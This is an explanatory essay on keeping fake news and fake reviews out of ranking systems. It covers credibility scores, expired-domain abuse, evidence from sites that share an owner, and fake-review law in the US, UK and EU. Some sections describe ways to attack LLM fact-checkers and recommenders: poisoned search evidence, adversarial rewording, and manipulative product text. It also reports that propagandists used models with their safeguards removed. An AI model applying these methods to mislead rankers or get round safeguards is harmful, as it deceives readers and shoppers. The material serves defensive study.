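For news, the closest thing to a purchase record is the publisher's history. *RAVE* (2025), a system that helps identify claims worth fact-checking, gives each web domain a credibility score between 0.4 and 1.0. The score estimates how reliable the source is in general and doesn't depend on whether a particular claim is true.

Reputation scores can mislead because they are attached to a domain, which can change hands. If the *Ashcombe Gazette* closes and lets its domain expire, a stranger can buy it and publish the false story about Saturday hours there. Any system that still uses the old score will treat the story as the *Gazette*'s work. French operators used expired domains in this way to get into Google Discover.

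A platform could reset the score when a domain is sold or stops publishing for months. That would catch many revived sites, but it would also penalise a journalist who buys the *Gazette*'s name to restart it honestly. It would miss a working newspaper that lets a contractor publish mass-produced articles on its domain, since the owner hasn't changed.

Reputation scores can also favour fame over accuracy. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), non-expert annotators rated about 95% of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy, which the paper describes as too generous and attributes to the outlets' popularity. For the automated ratings, the instructions allowed an LLM to give a source low credibility if there was virtually no information about it, as is the case when an outlet is new.

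### What other sources say

Checking a claim against independent evidence comes closest to testing whether it is true. An attacker then has to fake the evidence as well as the story. When Huang and colleagues gave an AI agent a search tool, it found support for far more of the claims in real articles than in altered or invented ones.

However, several search results can repeat the same falsehood because they share a source. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and a typical local site would report it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4, so three reports raise them to 64 to 9, or an 88% chance. If one operator owns all three sites, their reports count as one, and the chance is only 31%. A checker that counts pages instead of owners would greatly overestimate the chance that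 the claim is true. This matters in France, where many of the AI-generated news sites share an operator.

Wei and colleagues review several ways to mislead a checking system without altering its model. An attacker can write false supporting documents, put them where the system searches, or make them easier to retrieve. Rewording the claim can also lead the search to different evidence. If an AI agent checks a claim in several steps, it may carry an early mistake into all the later steps.

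Google's AI Overviews has already repeated false information about British pensions that had also appeared in Discover. A shop's AI assistant can do better if it can check claims against records the seller doesn't control. For example, if a seller says customers rarely return a jacket, the assistant could check the shop's own returns.

New events cause a different problem, because the first accurate report of a council vote has no more support than an invented one. A platform could hold unsupported stories back until someone confirms them, but news goes stale so quickly that even a one-day delay would make many accurate stories lose most of their readers. The policy would also favour large outlets, because others repeat their reports quickly.

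### Adding credibility to the score

A ranking system doesn't have to choose between trusting a source and blocking it. *RAVE* selects evidence with a formula that could also rank news:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{relevance} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{credibility}$$

The weight α sets how much relevance counts. *RAVE* uses 0.6, after trying values from 0.3 to 0.8 on one dataset.

Suppose a reader in Ashcombe has room for two stories on the screen. Here are four candidates with invented scores and, in brackets, their ranks:

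| Article | Relevance (α = 1) | Credibility | Score at α = 0.9 | Score at α = 0.8 | Score at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False library story, reworded to rank higher | 0.78 (1) | 0.4 | 0.742 (2) | 0.704 (3) | 0.628 (4) |
| Accurate story on a new local site | 0.76 (2) | 0.5 | 0.734 (3) | 0.708 (2) | 0.656 (3) |
| Accurate story in an established local paper | 0.74 (3) | 0.9 | 0.756 (1) | 0.772 (1) | 0.804 (1) |
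| National paper's story on library funding | 0.55 (4) | 1.0 | 0.595 (4) | 0.640 (4) | 0.730 (2) |

With a small credibility term (α = 0.9), the false story stays on the screen. Lowering α to 0.8 is enough to remove it and show both accurate local stories, and the average relevance of the top two falls only from 0.77 to 0.75. At 0.6, the national story replaces the new local site's story, so the reader loses a useful local story and average relevance drops to 0.645, 16% below the original.

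The credibility term also limits what rewording can achieve. At α = 0.8, the false story would need a relevance above 0.865 to rank first. But if its publisher bought an expired domain with a credibility of 0.9, the story would score 0.804 and rank first without any further rewording.

Hu and colleagues recommend ranking news partly by credibility and describe earlier recommenders that predict both whether a story is true and whether the user will like it. If the prediction of truth comes from the story's text, an attacker can rewrite the story to raise that score too. A publisher's record or an outside fact-check is harder to influence. Hu and colleagues also mention a gentler design, which shows verified stories on the same subject to people who have already seen a fake. A mistake in this design adds an unnecessary story to someone's feed but doesn't push an honest publisher's stories down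 the ranking.

Google's new expertise and trustworthiness check for Discover works more like a pass/fail test than a ranking factor. This is simpler, but it completely excludes a site that falls just below the threshold.

### Making wording matter less

A ranking system can also use text but be trained to depend less on its phrasing. In *PACT*, Chen and colleagues do this by training news recommenders on headlines rewritten by several kinds of attack. They tested three recommenders against three attacks that used LLMs not seen in training. In all nine combinations, *PACT* reduced promotion and exposure more than the other defences did, though its lead over the best of them was at most 3.0 percentage points against the LANCE attack. The trained recommender runs as fast as before. *PACT* limits how much a false story gains from a rewrite, but it doesn't lower the rank the story would have earned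 from its subject.

The same kind of training might reduce source bias, though the LANCE-style tests don't measure that. Huang, Bi and colleagues reduced this bias in search by changing the training passages, but this made the search somewhat less accurate.

Another option is defensive rewriting, in which the platform cleans up text before ranking it. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* tested this in 2024 by asking GPT-3.5 to correct errors in product titles that attackers had altered. The table shows how much of each attack's extra exposure the corrections removed:

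| Attack | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspells words) | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| PuncAttack (inserts punctuation) | 86% | 88% | 77% |
| BERT-ATTACK (replaces words) | 28% | 29% | 24% |
| TextFooler (replaces words) | 3% | 35% | 20% |

The corrections hardly changed the recommender's overall accuracy. They worked well on misspellings because "ePople" is obviously an error. "Little Inhabitants" is an odd name for a toy, but every word is spelled correctly, so a program that looks for errors has little to fix. Newer LLMs may know the real product name, but they still couldn't tell from a title whether a jacket is waterproof, and they might "correct" the deliberately odd name of a small brand.

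A platform can rewrite each title once, when the seller submits it. Screening products separately for every search takes more computation. *SCI-Defense* (2026) considers a shopping system in which an LLM usually ranks ten candidates, and allows one extra LLM call for each. A search could therefore need ten additional calls, which might let the system demote listings that contain invented testimonials or arguments written to sway the LLM.

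The easiest defence is to instruct the ranking LLM to look out for manipulation. *E-GEO* (2025) added such an instruction to five LLMs and tested them on fourteen kinds of manipulative rewriting, including fabricated evidence. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, which tended to lower their rank. DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini flagged fewer. But the LLM still relies on the description's wording, so a modest false claim without sales talk may get through.

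### Can the model refuse?

Developers can try to prevent false text by training LLMs to refuse requests for it. How often LLMs refuse depends on the model and the request. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues, whereas Vinay and colleagues found that GPT-4 nearly always produced disinformation on request.

A model's refusal to promote a well-known conspiracy theory is weak evidence that it will refuse to restyle a false text. To produce their L2 fakes, Hu and colleagues asked an LLM to act as a journalist and make a passage more convincing, without telling it that the passage was false. A press officer with an accurate announcement might make the same request. If 10 in every 1,000 such requests involve a fake, a model that refused them all would reject 990 honest requests to stop the other 10.

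The model could check the passage's claims first, but a search may find nothing about one town library's Saturday hours. A propagandist can also use a downloaded model with its safeguards removed, as the CopyCop network did.

Companies that run writing tools have information that a single request doesn't reveal, such as how many reviews a subscriber has generated. The FTC alleged that some subscribers to Rytr, an AI writing service, had generated tens of thousands of reviews, far more than an ordinary customer needs. A limit on volume would inconvenience very few honest users. The FTC also alleged that Rytr produced reviews with details unrelated to what the user had entered. A tool could ask for missing details instead of inventing them.

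### What the law adds

Legal penalties make fakes more expensive even when technical checks miss them. Since October 2024, a US rule has banned reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer used a product or what the experience was like. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) notes that the rule covers AI-generated reviews. Because the offence is misrepresentation, a real customer may still use an LLM to describe a real experience.

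Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. If a court counted 100 fake reviews separately and imposed the maximum for each, the seller would owe about $5.3 million. Actual settlements have varied widely:

- TruHeight and its two principals agreed to pay $750,000 over health claims as well as reviews.
- Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*. The allegations also covered shipping times and the origin of its cotton, and Shein did not admit liability.

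The case against Premium Home Service, filed in May 2026, also seeks civil penalties. Toolmakers face less pressure. In December 2025, the FTC sent ten companies warning letters about reviews, but it also withdrew its earlier order against the AI company Rytr. DLA Piper (2025) describes that decision as finding Rytr not responsible for such reviews.

Britain puts more of the burden on platforms. Fake reviews became a banned practice there in April 2025, and businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps against them. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes. These figures don't measure how many fake reviews disappeared. In March 2026 the CMA opened its first five formal cases under the new law, with possible fines of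 up to 10% of global turnover, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. The five companies include Just Eat and Autotrader. All five investigations were still open in October, according to Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026).

A 2019 directive added similar rules to EU consumer law. Traders may not submit or commission false reviews, and they may not say that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce these rules. When several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

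Enforcement is hardest against people abroad. Osborne notes that many of the people who trade in fake reviews affecting Canada are outside the country. She also asks whether platforms have a financial interest in letting the problem persist, since they can earn money from sales that fake reviews produce. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining this question in an investigation of Amazon, but has made no finding against the company.

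### The cost to newcomers and anonymous writers

Every signal that rewards a long record puts people without one at a disadvantage. In the ranking example at α = 0.6, the accurate new site lost its place to a barely relevant national story. If the platform gave all new sites a credibility of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the accurate story would score 0.736 and return to second place. But the publisher of the false story could then move it to a new address, where it would score 0.748 and take second place. An operator with a hundred sites can do this repeatedly, unlike an honest editor, who has only one name to build up.

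Small sellers face a similar problem, because losing a few honest reviews to a filter matters much more to a potter with six reviews than to a shop with thousands of orders. Osborne points out that sellers who see competitors buy fake reviews and can't challenge them may be tempted to buy some themselves. She recommends harsher penalties, including lower search rankings for the products involved. Those penalties need an appeal process, because a competitor could order obvious fakes for the potter's shop to try to get it demoted.

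According to Cripps' *Fake reviews*, guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority sets higher expectations for platforms that are larger or pose greater risks. A small review site would struggle to pay for the checks that Amazon can afford.

Anonymous writers may lose the most from identity checks. Suppose a librarian in Ashcombe learns that the council really does plan to end Saturday opening, and posts the news under a false name for fear of losing her job. She has no publishing record, and no independent source can confirm the plan yet. A system that relies on history and outside evidence would rank her post below the council's denial. A platform could let a journalist verify her identity in confidence and publish the story under the newspaper's name, but she would have to trust both the platform and the journalist not to reveal who she is.
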